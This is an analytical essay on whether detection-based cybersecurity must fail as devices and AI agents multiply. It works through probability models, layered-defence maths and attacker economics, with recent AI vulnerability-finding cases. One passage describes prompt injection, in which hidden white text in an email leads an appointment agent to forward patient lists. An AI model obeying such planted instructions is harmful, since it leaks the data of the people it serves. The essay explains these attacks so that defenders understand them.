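# Reactive cybersecurity at scale: whether defenders who act only after detection must lose as devices and AI agents multiply

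## What reactive security is, and the argument that it loses at scale

Reactive security is defence that acts only after a person or a monitoring program has detected a flaw, an attack or an intrusion. Examples include installing an update because a researcher found a hole in the old version, and disconnecting a laptop because it has started sending files to an unknown address. The alternative is prevention by design, in which engineers build in protection that works whether or not anybody notices an attack. Most organisations use both. According to a common argument, reactive security must fail as the world moves from billions of connected devices towards perhaps a trillion AI agents, because attacks will multiply faster than defenders can detect and respond to them.

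Reactive security was once an advance over relying on firewalls alone. *Agentic AI for Cyber Resilience* (Li and Zhu, 2025) divides the history of computer security into five overlapping periods. At first, computers were largely unconnected and had little protection. In the 1990s, organisations put firewalls around their networks, but an intruder who got past the firewall often met little resistance. So from the 2000s, defenders also monitored the inside of their networks, using antivirus software, intrusion detection systems and security operations centres, where analysts read the alerts. Li and Zhu write that in this reactive period alerts wore analysts down, responses came late, and defenders tended to treat each attack as a separate event when it was part of a longer campaign. Threat intelligence and then AI came later, and the older methods are still used alongside them.

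### The reactive cycle

Suppose a dental practice installs software that lets patients book appointments through its website. The company that sells the software has made a mistake that nobody has noticed yet. The form for uploading insurance papers accepts any file, including a program, and the server will run it. An exposure window opens the day the practice installs the software. This is the time during which attackers can use a flaw, known or unknown, against a machine before something protects it.

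Some months later an attacker finds the mistake and writes an exploit, code that takes advantage of it. A scanning program then searches the internet for every site with the same booking software and tries the exploit on each. The exploit works on the practice's server, and the attacker now controls the machine remotely.

Two hours later, monitoring software records that the web server has opened a command prompt, which it never does in normal operation, and raises an alert. The alert joins several hundred others in a queue at the practice's IT contractor, and an analyst opens it the next morning. Someone then has to decide whether to take the site down. That would lose the practice a day of bookings, needlessly if the alert is false, but every hour of delay gives an intruder, if there is one, more time to copy patient records.

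The analyst judges the intrusion real, cuts the server off from the network, deletes the attacker's program and changes the passwords. This containment helps one dental practice but leaves the flaw in the software. To remove the flaw, the software company must write, test and publish a patch, and each customer must install it, which many do late. The cycle can also begin without an intrusion, when a researcher finds the flaw and reports it, but the company and its customers must still take the same steps.

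*Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (Guo, Potter and colleagues, 2025) gives a more formal version of this sequence, dividing defence into testing, detection, triage (working out what happened and how serious it is), developing a remedy, and deploying it. Only testing normally comes before an attack. In the dental practice, a server that refused to run uploaded files would have made the later stages unnecessary for this flaw.

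### Endpoints, agents and how many there are

The booking server is an endpoint. For this argument, an endpoint is anything on a network that someone can attack and take over: a computer, phone, server, connected device or AI agent. Security companies often use the word more narrowly, for the machines that run their software.

An AI agent is a program in which an AI model chooses actions and carries them out with tools, accounts or other software. Li and Zhu describe the usual parts: a language model that interprets and plans, a memory that lasts from one task to the next, and tools through which the agent queries or changes other systems. People set the agent's goals and may step in, and the agent uses the results of each action to plan what to do next. At the dental practice, such an agent might read incoming mail, check the calendar and move appointments.

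That agent is vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker puts instructions in text the agent reads so that the agent will follow them. A message that looks like an appointment request could include white text on a white background telling the agent to forward the day's patient list to an outside address. Guo and colleagues describe a related danger for an agent that writes database queries: an attacker's wording may lead the model to write code that retrieves records the attacker has no right to see. Neither attack requires an ordinary programming error, because the model receives both its owner's instructions and the attacker's message as text and may act on either.

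Estimates of the current number of connected devices agree fairly well. The market research firm Transforma Insights, in *Global IoT connections will grow from 21 billion in 2025* (April 2026), counted 21 billion active devices in the Internet of Things (IoT), such as meters, cameras, televisions and sensors, at the end of 2025. IoT Analytics (2026) estimated 21.1 billion for the same date, and Ericsson's *IoT connections outlook* gave 22.3 billion. The forecasts differ more. Ericsson expects 47.1 billion connections in 2031, while Transforma Insights expects 48 billion only in 2035. IoT counts usually exclude phones. If these do, smartphones add roughly 7.74 billion, the number of subscriptions in Ericsson's November 2026 figures, which Baburajan K (2026) reported in *Ericsson Mobility Report*. The total of about 30 billion endpoints is rough because a subscription is not quite a device,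 and it omits laptops and servers.

An attacker on the internet cannot directly reach all 30 billion devices, however. Ericsson classes 17.5 billion of its 22.3 billion connections as short-range, meaning Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and similar radio links, and many such devices reach the internet only through a router or hub, if they reach it at all. Transforma Insights expects one of the two largest groups by 2035 to be inventory devices, above all electronic shelf labels, which hold little more than a price. But almost 60% of the devices in Transforma's 2025 count belong to consumers, and few households have anyone to monitor security alerts.

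At Ericsson's growth rate of 13% a year, devices alone would take about three decades to reach a trillion, so the argument depends on software agents, which nobody has to manufacture and ship. Few of today's devices would serve as agents by themselves. IoT Analytics estimated that fewer than 1% of them had dedicated AI hardware in December 2025.

### The defender's dilemma

The belief that defenders are at a disadvantage is much older than these numbers. People usually say that an attacker has to succeed only once, while a defender has to succeed every time. The Provisional IRA made the same point after bombing the Brighton hotel where Margaret Thatcher was staying in October 1984. It told the British government that the IRA had to be lucky only once, while the government would always have to be lucky.

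*Writing Secure Code*, by Michael Howard and David LeBlanc of Microsoft (second edition, December 2002), set out the idea for programmers. O'Reilly's contents list for the book gives four principles under "The Attacker's Advantage and the Defender's Dilemma". The first is that "the defender must defend all points; the attacker can choose the weakest point." The second is that defenders can guard only against known attacks, while attackers look for unknown weaknesses. The third is that defenders must be constantly vigilant, while attackers strike when they like, and the fourth is that defenders must follow rules that attackers ignore. The saying about succeeding once combines the first and third. The second matters most for reactive security, because a defender who can guard only against known attacks can't guard against a new one until somebody discovers it.

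That claim met an objection almost at once. Fred Cohen (2003), in a review of *Writing Secure Code*, called it an excellent example of why one needs a "design basis", which in engineering means a stated set of conditions that a structure has to withstand, whatever causes them. Cohen also complained that the book spread a single problem, the failure to separate data from control, over many chapters. When a program has this fault, material it should only store or display can control what it does. A program that keeps the two separate stops a whole class of attacks, including ones nobody has thought of yet, and its maker needs no list of known attacks. The dental practice's upload form fails to separate them, as does an agent that follows instructions in an email. Cohen's objection therefore applies well beyond Microsoft software, but it helps only where designers can separate data from control,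 which is hard with language models.

*The Defender's Dilemma*, a 2015 report by Martin Libicki, Lillian Ablon and Tim Webb of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, treats the defender's problem largely as one of cost, including both what organisations spend on security and what they still lose to attacks. This is a different question from whether an attacker ever gets in, because an organisation can suffer intrusions every year and still spend sensibly.

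Guo and colleagues restated the old saying for the age of AI and broke it down into three advantages they think attackers have.

Failure hurts defenders more than attackers. An attacker whose exploit fails loses almost nothing by adjusting it and trying again. For a defender, a false alarm interrupts legitimate work, and a missed attack may undo the entire defence. An AI-written patch must also be correct before anyone installs it, which brings people back into the process to check it.

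Repairing a flaw also takes more time and resources than exploiting it. Defenders have to test a patch, resolve conflicts with other software, distribute it everywhere and verify that it works. Some old systems never receive one. Attackers can use the published patch to find the flaw, then attack anyone who has not yet installed it.

Finally, attackers want scale from their tools, while defenders want reliability. An attacker with a million targets can tolerate a high failure rate, because an AI system that fails against one target may succeed against the next. Defenders hesitate to hand critical systems to a model whose outputs they can't explain or predict.

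These arguments date from early 2025 and rest on the structure of the situation. Guo and colleagues don't measure how large each advantage is. The difference in reliability depends on how good the models are, so that advantage is the most likely to shrink as models improve, whereas the work of distributing a patch to a million customers shrinks only if the customers' own systems change. Guo and colleagues also limit their forecast to the short term. They write that large organisations have more computing power and expertise than most attackers and can use several layers of defence. In the longer run, they expect automated patching and software with mathematically proved properties to gradually shift the balance towards defenders.

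### The argument in five premises

The saying about succeeding once contains no number of endpoints, so it applies to a castle as well as to the internet. The argument from scale adds the claim that the defender's position gets worse as the network grows. Set out in full, it has five premises:

1. More endpoints and more attempts mean more successful entries.
2. A network multiplies attacks but not repairs.
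3. Detection and repair together take longer than the attack.
4. The capacity to detect and repair grows more slowly than the number of endpoints.
5. AI agents increase both the number of endpoints and the speed of attack.

From these it concludes that defenders who act only after detection must lose, and by a growing margin.

The premise about entries follows almost by arithmetic if attackers try more targets when there are more of them. That condition is plausible because, as Guo and colleagues describe, attackers lose little when an attempt fails.

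The claim that networks multiply attacks but not repairs is open to dispute, because a patch is software and can be copied as easily as an exploit. In the example, one exploit works against every practice with the same booking software, while the contractor's morning of cleaning up helps a single customer. The work of testing a patch, scheduling it and persuading the customer to accept it is harder to copy. A network whose machines accept patches automatically multiplies repairs as well.

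Speed and capacity can both be measured, and they interact. A team that can handle a hundred alerts a day falls further behind every day if it receives a hundred and ten, so a small shortfall in capacity grows into a long delay. Whether capacity must lag depends on how much of the work people have to do by hand. In early 2025, Guo and colleagues found that AI was widely used to detect attacks but rarely used for triage and repair, where the queue forms. The premise about AI agents strengthens all the others, but it covers only the attacker's gain in speed, and defenders can use agents too.

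### What it means to lose

People who say that defenders are losing may mean one of three things, each of which needs quite different evidence: that some endpoint is always compromised, that the compromised share (the fraction of endpoints that attackers hold at a given moment) is rising, or that total harm is outgrowing what defenders can absorb.

A short calculation shows how the first two differ. Suppose that attackers enter a fraction *a* of the healthy endpoints each day, and that defenders take *T* days on average to recover one. In a steady state, entries and recoveries balance, which gives a compromised share of *aT*/(1 + *aT*), or roughly *aT* while the share is small. The number of endpoints does not appear in the formula. As an invented example, if attackers enter one in 100,000 healthy endpoints each day and recovery takes ten days, the share is about 0.01%. That is 2 million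 compromised machines among 20 billion endpoints and 100 million among a trillion, fifty times as many at the same share.

So some endpoint is compromised at every moment in both worlds, and would be even with far better defences. That alone does not mean defenders have lost. Li and Zhu start from the view that absolute security is neither achievable nor affordable, and call for systems that keep their essential functions during an attack and recover quickly.

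The share of endpoints that are compromised rises only if attackers enter a larger fraction of endpoints each day or recovery takes longer. The premises about networks, capacity and AI agents are meant to explain why this would happen. The premise that repair is slower than attack is not enough by itself, because a long but constant delay makes the share large without making it grow.

The argument that reactive security fails, and that societies should therefore pay for something else, depends on total harm outgrowing what defenders can absorb. A rise in the share of devices that attackers control doesn't prove this, because attackers might hold more and more cheap cameras and do little with them. Harm can also grow while the share stays the same. When a botnet, a collection of hijacked machines under one operator's command, attacks a hospital, the harm depends on the absolute number of machines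 sending traffic, and 100 million is much worse than 2 million. Harm also grows if the typical endpoint changes from a shelf label to an agent with access to a bank account.

The five premises cover entries, speed and capacity, but not harm. The conclusion that reactive defenders must lose therefore depends on two further assumptions. The first is that the average damage from a compromised endpoint does not fall fast enough to offset the growth in the number of compromised endpoints. The second is that the means to bear the damage do not grow as fast as the total damage.

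## Many attempts, one success: the arithmetic of scale

Elementary probability establishes part of the premise that more endpoints and more attempts mean more successful entries. Suppose attackers have a small probability *p* of breaching any one endpoint within a year, independent of what happens to the others. One endpoint escapes with probability 1 − *p*, and all *N* escape with probability (1 − *p*)^*N*, so the chance of at least one breach is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. Because 1 − *p* is less than 1, (1 − *p*)^*N* approaches zero as *N* grows, and the chance of at least one breach approaches 1.

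The chance of at least one breach rises quickly with the number of endpoints. If each endpoint has a 0.1% chance of being breached in a year (an invented figure), the chance of at least one breach that year is 9.5% for 100 endpoints, 63% for 1,000 and 99.995% for 10,000. Better protection only raises the number of endpoints at which a breach becomes almost certain. Even if the chance per endpoint were one in a billion, a network of 20 billion endpoints would still be almost certain to have a breach every year.

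So the premise is true in its weakest form, that at least one attack will succeed, but this was already true for a single company with 10,000 laptops. Going from 20 billion endpoints to a trillion barely changes the probability, which is already practically 1. If growth makes the defender's position worse, it must do so in some other way.

### How many endpoints attackers hold at once

The number of endpoints in attackers' hands, *C*, does grow with the network. Its size follows from the steady state described earlier, in which entries and repairs balance. With the attack rate *a* per year and the average repair time *T* in years:

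*a*(*N* − *C*) = *C*/*T*, which gives *C* = *N* × *aT*/(1 + *aT*).

When *aT* is small, *C* is close to *N* × *a* × *T*, the number of endpoints times the yearly attack rate times the repair time. Hospitals use the same rule to estimate how many beds are occupied from daily admissions and the average length of stay.

With an invented attack rate of 0.1% a year and a repair time of 30 days, attackers would hold about 1.6 million endpoints at any moment if there were 20 billion in total, and about 82 million if there were a trillion. The compromised share is 0.0082% in both cases. For attackers to hold 1% of endpoints, the attack rate would have to rise to about 12% a year, or the repair time to about ten years.

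Growth can still raise the share of endpoints that attackers hold indirectly, by making repairs take longer. A fixed *T* assumes that repair capacity grows with the network. Suppose instead that the world's defenders can together repair at most 25 million endpoints a year. With 20 billion endpoints, attackers take over 20 million a year and the defenders keep up. With a trillion, attackers take over about a billion a year and the backlog grows by about 975 million annually. After ten years attackers would hold nearly 1% of all endpoints, and the share would still be rising. The argument that reactive security fails at scale therefore depends much more on the premise about repair capacity than on the premise about entries.

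The attack rate may also change with size. It depends on the resources an attacker needs for each attack, and when an attack spreads by itself, the rate rises with the number of endpoints already compromised.

### One bug against a million

Attackers also get in more often if they find flaws before defenders do. In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson illustrated the defender's dilemma with numbers. He imagined a product like Windows 2000 with a million bugs, each so obscure that a tester would need a billion hours on average to find it. Paddy, who works for the IRA, wants to break into the British Army's computer and can test for 1,000 hours a year. Brian, whose job is to stop Paddy, has the source code, dozens of PhDs and the help of allied governments, which together give him 10 million hours of testing a year.

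Anderson's *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* describes a system with a million bugs, each of which causes a failure once in a billion hours, so together they produce one failure every 1,000 hours. Paddy, an attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year, finds about one bug a year. Brian, a defender who tests for 10 million hours a year, finds 10,000, but the chance that Paddy's bug is among them is only 1%. (Anderson's text gives 100,000 bugs and a 10% chance, which would take 100 million hours a year.) To be 99% sure of having found any particular bug, Brian would have to test for 4.6 billion hours, which would take him 460 years.

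Anderson considered several ways the defender's odds might improve. If only 1% of the bugs matter for security, Paddy just needs 100 volunteers, or a grey market for swapping discoveries. A single change might also remove many bugs at once. If half of them were stack overflows, in which a program writes data past the end of the memory reserved for it, a new compiler might eliminate them all. Brian would need 69 years of testing to remove as many. Even then, Paddy would find a bug every two years.

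The remaining option is to make the security-critical part of the system small enough to search completely for flaws. Anderson did not expect this to happen soon because it would make applications harder to write, and platform vendors depend on application developers.

### Whether the bugs can run out

Paddy, the attacker, wins because Brian, the defender, can't find every bug, but Mozilla now thinks it can find every bug in its Firefox browser. In *The zero-days are numbered*, published in April 2026, it reported that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model from Anthropic, had found 271 vulnerabilities, all fixed in a single release. Mozilla argues that attackers had benefited until then from bugs that only a skilled person could find, because an attacker can spend months of expert work on one bug and a defender can't do that for every bug. It has seen no type of flaw that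 people can find and the model can't. Because "the defects are finite", it expects the attackers' advantage to wear away once finding any bug takes little effort.

Anderson's figures support this reasoning up to a point. Suppose AI makes both Paddy and Brian a thousand times faster, and Brian fixes every bug as soon as he finds it. In the first year Paddy finds about 100 bugs, far more than before. But Brian does the equivalent of 10 billion hours of testing that year, which leaves about 45 of the million bugs. Paddy's chance of finding one of those the following year is about 0.5%. When both sides speed up equally, the side that has to be thorough gains more, but only after a bad first year.

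In that calculation, every bug is equally hard to find. In *Security in Open versus Closed Systems*, Anderson let the difficulty vary. Testers then find the obvious bugs early and take longer and longer to find the obscure ones, so the chance that the next test exposes a flaw falls only as *K*/*t*, where *t* is the amount of testing so far and *K* depends on the original quality of the code. If both sides test a thousand times faster, the attacker's chance per test falls to a thousandth, but the attacker also runs a thousand times as many tests, so neither side gains.

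There is little evidence so far that real programs are running out of bugs. Eric Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, looked for a decline in the rate at which people find flaws in a given program, using data from the early 2000s, and could not rule out that the rate is constant. Daniel Stenberg (2026), who leads the development of the file-transfer program curl, suggested looking at how old flaws are when they are found. If tools have already found nearly all the old flaws, new reports should concern recent code. In April, neither the average nor the median age of curl's flaws at discovery had begun to fall. Stenberg concluded that curl was not close to zero bugs, but warned that a single project is weak evidence. In October he announced that he was preparing fixes for 22 more vulnerabilities (Stenberg, 2026, *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*).

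Firefox also still had vulnerabilities after its April clean-up. OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 that were previously unknown, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026). Firefox 159, released on 27 October, fixed 167 vulnerabilities, 108 of them in the second-highest severity class, according to Security NEXT's *ブラウザ最新版「Firefox 159」が公開* (2026). However, these totals are a poor guide to the trend. Braun and Kerschbaumer's *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* (2026) explains that Mozilla used to group the memory bugs it found internally under one entry and now lists each separately.

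Work on the Linux kernel fits Anderson's picture of bugs that vary in difficulty, because each better method found flaws that the previous one had missed. A team at Arizona State University found about 300 flaws in the kernel with older GPT models, according to WeLiveSecurity (2026). The total rose to about 600 when the team adopted workflows like those used with Mythos, and to about 1,000 when it also trained the models on the properties of known vulnerabilities.

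By then the team was finding flaws faster than it could write them up and propose fixes. 何 (2026), in *AI抓漏量暴增 Firefox團隊近三成精力疲於修補漏洞*, reported that Firefox engineers likewise spend 27% of their effort on security repairs, up from about 10% a year earlier. The security writer Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, agreed with Mozilla that the technology favours defenders, but only if they can patch flaws and get the patches to users quickly.

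Defenders might gain a good deal without ever eliminating every vulnerability. The Internet Security Research Group (ISRG) forecasts that projects with enough money and motivation might remove as much as 95% of their existing vulnerabilities by the end of 2026. Keeping the number that low would be hard, because any change to the code, even a fix, can add a flaw. In Anderson's example, a 95% reduction would leave the attacker, Paddy, finding one bug every 20 years. Twenty attackers like him, working separately, would still find one a year between them.

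### Adding layers faster than attackers

A single bug may not get an attacker all the way in. In *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, Andrew Lohn (2025) analysed layered defence, where an attacker has to get past several defences. Worms and botnets today mostly repeat one technique, so their attempts against a given target tend to all fail or all succeed. Lohn asked what would change if AI made every attempt different.

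Let a target have *n* defences, each of which fails against a given attempt with probability *p*. (Here *p* describes a single defence, where before it described a whole endpoint.) An attempt succeeds only if all the defences fail, which happens with probability *p*^*n*. Over *N* independent attempts, the chance of at least one breach is

*L* = 1 − (1 − *p*^*n*)^*N*.

This is the formula for many endpoints with *p*^*n* in place of *p*. To reach a given small *L*, attackers need about *L*/*p*^*n* attempts, a number that grows exponentially with the number of layers. If each defence fails one time in ten, one more layer cancels out a tenfold increase in attempts. Even when each defence fails 43% of the time, as in one of Lohn's examples, 18 layers keep the chance of any breach below 5% against 100,000 attempts, and 37 do so against a trillion.

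Lohn's next version is closer to reactive security. No defence stops the attacker for good, but each takes time *τ* to overcome, and meanwhile defenders detect intruders at a rate *λ*. The attacker gets past one defence unnoticed with probability e^(−*λτ*) and past all of them with probability e^(−*λτn*), so

*L* = 1 − (1 − e^(−*λτn*))^*N*.

If detecting an attacker takes as long on average as breaking one defence, *λτ* is 1. The target then needs 15 defences against 100,000 attempts and 31 against a trillion to stay within the same 5% limit. If both sides speed up equally, *λτ* stays the same, and a few extra defences offset the additional attempts attackers can make in a year. If only the attackers double their speed, *λτ* falls to one half, and the target needs 62 defences against a trillion attempts. For this target, doubling the attackers' relative speed therefore requires more extra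 defences (31) than a ten-million-fold increase in attempts (16).

Lohn writes that it is hard to predict whether AI will give attackers such a lead. Attackers already automate their scanning, and phishing has to wait for a person to fall for it. Defenders can also slow attacks by measures such as requiring human approval for risky actions or locking an account after failed logins.

In Lohn's last version the attackers learn. A defence that an attacker has once broken stays broken for that attacker, who can then work on the next. With a chance *p* of success per attempt, the attacker fails (1 − *p*)/*p* times on average before breaking each defence, or *n*(1 − *p*)/*p* times in all. If each failed attempt goes unnoticed with probability *u*, the chance that at least one of *N* attackers gets through everything unseen is

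*L* = 1 − (1 − *u*^(*n*(1 − *p*)/*p*))^*N*.

Lohn's example has 100,000 attackers and 15 defences. Each defence takes 20 attempts on average to break, and defenders detect 5% of attempts. An attacker fails 285 times on average while breaking all 15, and the chance of going unnoticed is about 1 in 2.2 million. The chance that at least one of the 100,000 attackers succeeds is therefore 4.4%. Against a trillion attackers, that chance is about 7% with 31 defences and about 3% with 32. Defenders therefore need roughly twice as many defences to keep the risk similar against ten million times as many attackers.

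These figures are too favourable to the defender, because the formula treats every attacker as having average luck. Among 100,000 attackers, some will be much luckier than average, and they are the ones who get in. If an attacker has a 5% chance of breaking a defence on each attempt and a 5% chance of being detected after each failure, they get past that defence undetected 51% of the time. Fifteen such defences let through four or five of the 100,000 attackers on average, and the chance of at least one breach is 99%. Keeping that chance below 5% requires 22 defences against 100,000 attackers and 46 against a trillion.

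Lohn's main result still holds after this correction, since the number of defences only doubles. But it is sensitive to the detection rate. Against a trillion attackers, defenders would need 29 defences if they noticed 10% of failed attempts, and 79 if they noticed 2.5%.

Few endpoints have anything like 46 defences. Lohn points out that an exposed web service may have only a filter in front of it and a check on what users enter. The dental practice's booking server lacked that check. Each added defence also costs money and may slow down or annoy users.

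### When defences fail together

The learning model depends on defenders repairing everything an intruder has broken as soon as they detect the intruder. Otherwise the next attacker faces fewer defences. With 22 defences and 100,000 attackers, the chance of a breach is about 4%. If five of the defences stay broken, the chance rises to 69%.

Users can go without a repair even after someone has found the fault. OpenAI found and fixed a bug in Brotli, Google's compression library, in February 2026, but nobody marked it as a security problem, so no patch reached users for eight months, according to *Brotli’s “harmless” bug just became an RCE affecting half the internet* (BagheeraAltered, 2026). The bug can let an attacker run code by sending specially prepared compressed data. *CVE-2026-111497 Brotli Bug Reaches Far Beyond Node.js* (OpenSourceMalware, 2026) reports that programmers had copied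 the faulty decoder into language runtimes, databases and web clients, and that each copy needs its own fix.

Lohn also assumes that each attacker works alone, reasoning that attackers who share what they know risk being overheard by defenders. If they did share, and nobody made repairs in the meantime, 46 defences that each take 20 attempts to break would fall after about 920 attempts in total, so a trillion attackers would not need one attempt each. The risk of being overheard would also do little to stop a thousand AI agents that belong to one operator from sharing. But Lohn also leaves out a benefit to defenders. When they change a password or patch a flaw because of one attacker, they shut out every other attacker who was relying on it.

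The most important assumption is that defences fail independently, because all three versions multiply their separate chances of failure. Suppose instead that there is a probability *q* that attackers learn of a single flaw that gets them past every layer. In the version where defences block attacks outright, the chance of a breach becomes

*L* = *q* + (1 − *q*)(1 − (1 − *p*^*n*)^*N*),

which is never less than *q*. If *q* is 1% a year, a target with 1,500 defences still has at least a 1% chance of a breach every year.

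In October 2026, two flaws in PHP, the programming language behind most websites, affected Palo Alto Networks' firewalls, which organisations buy to protect their servers. The firewalls' management software used PHP. When PHP runs out of memory, it can leave data in a state that lets an attacker run code, according to the company's *Impact of Critical Vulnerabilities in PHP* (2026). Zorz's *What the PHP2Shell vulnerability means for Fortinet, Cisco and Palo Alto customers* (2026) reported that on 22 October the flaws affected every version of the firewalls' operating system and no fix was available. Four days later, only some versions had a fix, according to Security NEXT's *「PHP2Shell」「HTTP2Shell」のいずれも影響* (2026). The Brotli bug affected the same operating system.

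By the end of the month attackers had taken full control of Palo Alto firewalls. Arghire (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell Attacks Root Palo Alto Firewalls but Fail Against WordPress* that more than 22.6 million systems on the internet were potentially vulnerable to the PHP flaws, yet no attacker had compromised a site running the publishing software WordPress. A shared flaw therefore doesn't guarantee that every system with it fails at once. The risk to a firewall depended heavily on whether outsiders could reach its management page. But an organisation that counted its firewall and its PHP web server as two independent layers of defence was overestimating its protection.

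Shared flaws also change what an average attack rate means. A rate of 0.1% a year could mean that attackers take about 20 million of 20 billion endpoints every year, give or take a few thousand. It could also mean that one program runs on a tenth of all endpoints and has a 1% chance each year of a flaw that lets attackers take every copy. The long-run average is the same, but in the second case nothing happens in most years, and in a bad year attackers take 2 billion endpoints, or 100 billion if there are a trillion. Defenders with enough staff for the average year would then have a hundred times more work than they could handle.

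## Why most weak targets are not attacked

The calculations so far took the attack rate as given, but it depends on what attackers can afford. This is the basis of the main objection to the premise that more endpoints mean more successful entries. Most internet users neglect basic precautions, yet most of them come to no harm in any given year. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) attributes this to the economics of crime, since many attacks that would work against a particular person lose money when a criminal tries them on everyone.

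### A thousand users for every attacker

Herley (2014) pointed out in *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* that there are too few attackers for every defender to face a determined one, as the saying that a defender has to succeed every time assumes they do. About two billion people used the internet at the time. Even if there had been two million cybercriminals, a third as many as there were software developers, users would have outnumbered them a thousand to one. A criminal working 2,000 hours a year could have spent two hours on each of those thousand people.

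Suppose every break-in requires a person's attention, and *m* attackers each complete *k* break-ins a year. In a network of *N* endpoints, the attack rate *a* is then about *mk*/*N* per endpoint. Attackers control roughly *N* × *a* × *T* endpoints at any time, where *T* is the average repair time. This equals *mkT*, which does not depend on the size of the network. If the network grew from 20 billion endpoints to a trillion while *m*, *k* and *T* stayed the same, attackers would control as many endpoints as before, and the compromised share would fall to a fiftieth of its previous level.

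The result is different for a scalable attack, whose cost grows more slowly than the number of people attacked. Doubling the number of targets for spam or a worm, for example, costs the attacker very little. According to Herley, most types of attack are not scalable, because they require work on each target, such as researching a victim's history or standing close enough to read a screen. Scalable attacks are also conspicuous, so they alert defenders and attract competing criminals. But they reach everyone, so Herley concluded that everyone needs to defend against them. The attack on the dental practice was scalable, so the shortage of attackers would not have protected it.

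### The profit condition

Criminals who want money can keep up an attack only if the average attempt, including failures, brings in more than it costs. That cost includes finding victims and turning access into money. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) quotes a 2021 estimate that some ransomware groups spend at least $100,000 a month on staff, servers and tools, though it is unclear what kind of group the estimate covers. If such a group attacks ten companies and only one pays, that ransom has to cover the cost of all ten attacks.

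Florêncio and Herley give the example of a bank customer whose account can be opened with their dog's name. Suppose, with invented figures, that finding out one dog's name costs a criminal $1 of working time, that the name opens the account for one person in 10,000, and that each such account yields $500. Researching a million people then costs $1 million and brings in $50,000, so the criminal loses $950,000 even though the 100 vulnerable accounts are easy to rob. The outcome of attacking a whole population therefore depends on the effort required for everyone in it, whereas the defender's dilemma assumes that the weakest point decides the outcome.

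### Finding the profitable victims

The criminal would make money by researching only those 100 people, but cannot identify them. The 2014 article quantifies an argument from Herley's *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010) that attackers who spend effort on each victim need victims whose value is well above average and visible from outside.

Call a target viable if attacking it would bring in more than it costs, and let *d* be the fraction of the population that is viable. The criminal looks for signs of viability, such as an address or an occupation. A share *s* of viable targets show these signs, and so does a share *f* of the others. By Bayes' theorem, the chance that someone with the signs is viable is

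P(viable | signs) = *ds* / (*ds* + (1 − *d*)*f*).

In Herley's example, a person who shows certain signs has a 90% chance of being a viable victim when one person in 100 is viable, but only a 0.09% chance when one in 100,000 is. Herley approximated this chance as *d* × *s*/*f*, where *d* is the share of people who are viable, so a thousandfold drop in *d* reduces the chance a thousandfold.

The approximation is accurate only when the chance is small, and 90% is too high. Under the full formula, for the criminal to be right 90% of the time at the higher density, the signs must be 891 times as common among viable people as among others. If all viable people show the signs, the criminal finds 10,000 viable people and about 1,110 others in a population of a million. At the lower density, the criminal finds 10 viable people and about 1,120 others. The chance that a person with the signs is viable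 is then 0.9%, which is ten times Herley's figure but still means that more than 99 attacks out of 100 are wasted.

Signs that reliably identify viable people are hard to find. If one person in 10,000 is viable and the criminal needs one attack in 20 to succeed, the signs must be about 500 times as common among viable people as among the rest. For comparison, Herley cites figures in which a positive mammogram is about 14 times as common among women with breast cancer as among women without it, after decades of research on large numbers of patients. A criminal who acts only on the strongest signs misses most of the viable people. In another of Herley's examples, fewer than 1% of viable people are worth attacking.

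A larger network contains more viable victims, but they are no easier to find if their share of the population stays the same. They become harder to find if growth comes mainly from endpoints with nothing worth stealing. The same economics may help explain why attackers exploit only a small share of recorded flaws.

### Turning access into money

A thief with a stolen bank password can order a transfer, but the bank can usually reverse it after discovering the fraud. Thieves therefore recruit money mules, who receive the transfer and send the money on in a way that can't be reversed, often without knowing it was stolen. A mule is useful only once or twice before the payments start to bounce. According to Herley, the supply of mules limits this kind of theft more than the supply of passwords does.

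Other kinds of access were worth even less. Herley reports that a botnet responsible for a third of the world's spam in 2010 apparently earned its owners $2.7 million. In another of Herley's examples, attackers spent several hours taking over the journalist Mat Honan's Twitter and iTunes accounts and wiping several devices. The attack was a disaster for Honan, but it would probably have disappointed anyone who did it for money.

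This part of the argument is now dated because cryptocurrency lets thieves take payments that no bank can reverse. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan et al., 2025) cites an estimate that criminals laundered more than $75 billion in stolen cryptocurrency through scam-linked accounts in four years. Herley mentioned ransomware only as a further possibility that works best against people without good backups.

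### Attackers who do not need a profit

Herley restricted the argument to attackers who want money. An intelligence service can spend months on a target that would never repay the expense, and a saboteur gains from the damage itself, so both may attack weak targets that would be unprofitable for a thief.

The argument also applies poorly to machines that attackers want to use as weapons. A camera can send junk traffic whether or not its owner has any money, so nearly every connected camera is a viable target and the attacker doesn't have to search for the right victim. Herley cites a price of $100 to $180 per thousand infected machines in developed countries. Access to one machine therefore cost less than 20 cents, which fits the view that access is hard to turn into money. But at that price an attacker could also assemble a million machines for $100,000 to $180,000, and the price doesn't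 measure the harm to a hospital that those machines then attack.

### Cheaper attacks on unpopular software

For profit-seekers, Herley's argument depends on each target costing time, and AI may now do much of that work. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, start from a simple model:

value of an attack = (profit per victim × number of victims) − cost of finding the flaw and writing the exploit.

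Much of the cost of writing an exploit is the same whether a program has a thousand users or a million. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) gives this as the reason attackers have concentrated on widely used software. If AI reduces the cost, programs with few users become worth attacking too. AI could also raise the profit per victim by identifying which data each one would pay most to get back or keep secret.

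Carlini and colleagues tested the effect on costs by giving Claude 3.7 Sonnet the source code of 200 Chrome extensions, each with fewer than 1,000 users. The model flagged 54 as vulnerable. The researchers checked these by hand and confirmed 19 flaws, three of them serious. One extension took its settings from a web address whose registration had lapsed, so an attacker could have registered it and sent malicious code to every user.

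Running the model cost $270, or $90 per serious flaw. The researchers thought this was too expensive for criminals, because companies with millions of users paid an average of only $501 for reports of the same type of flaw.

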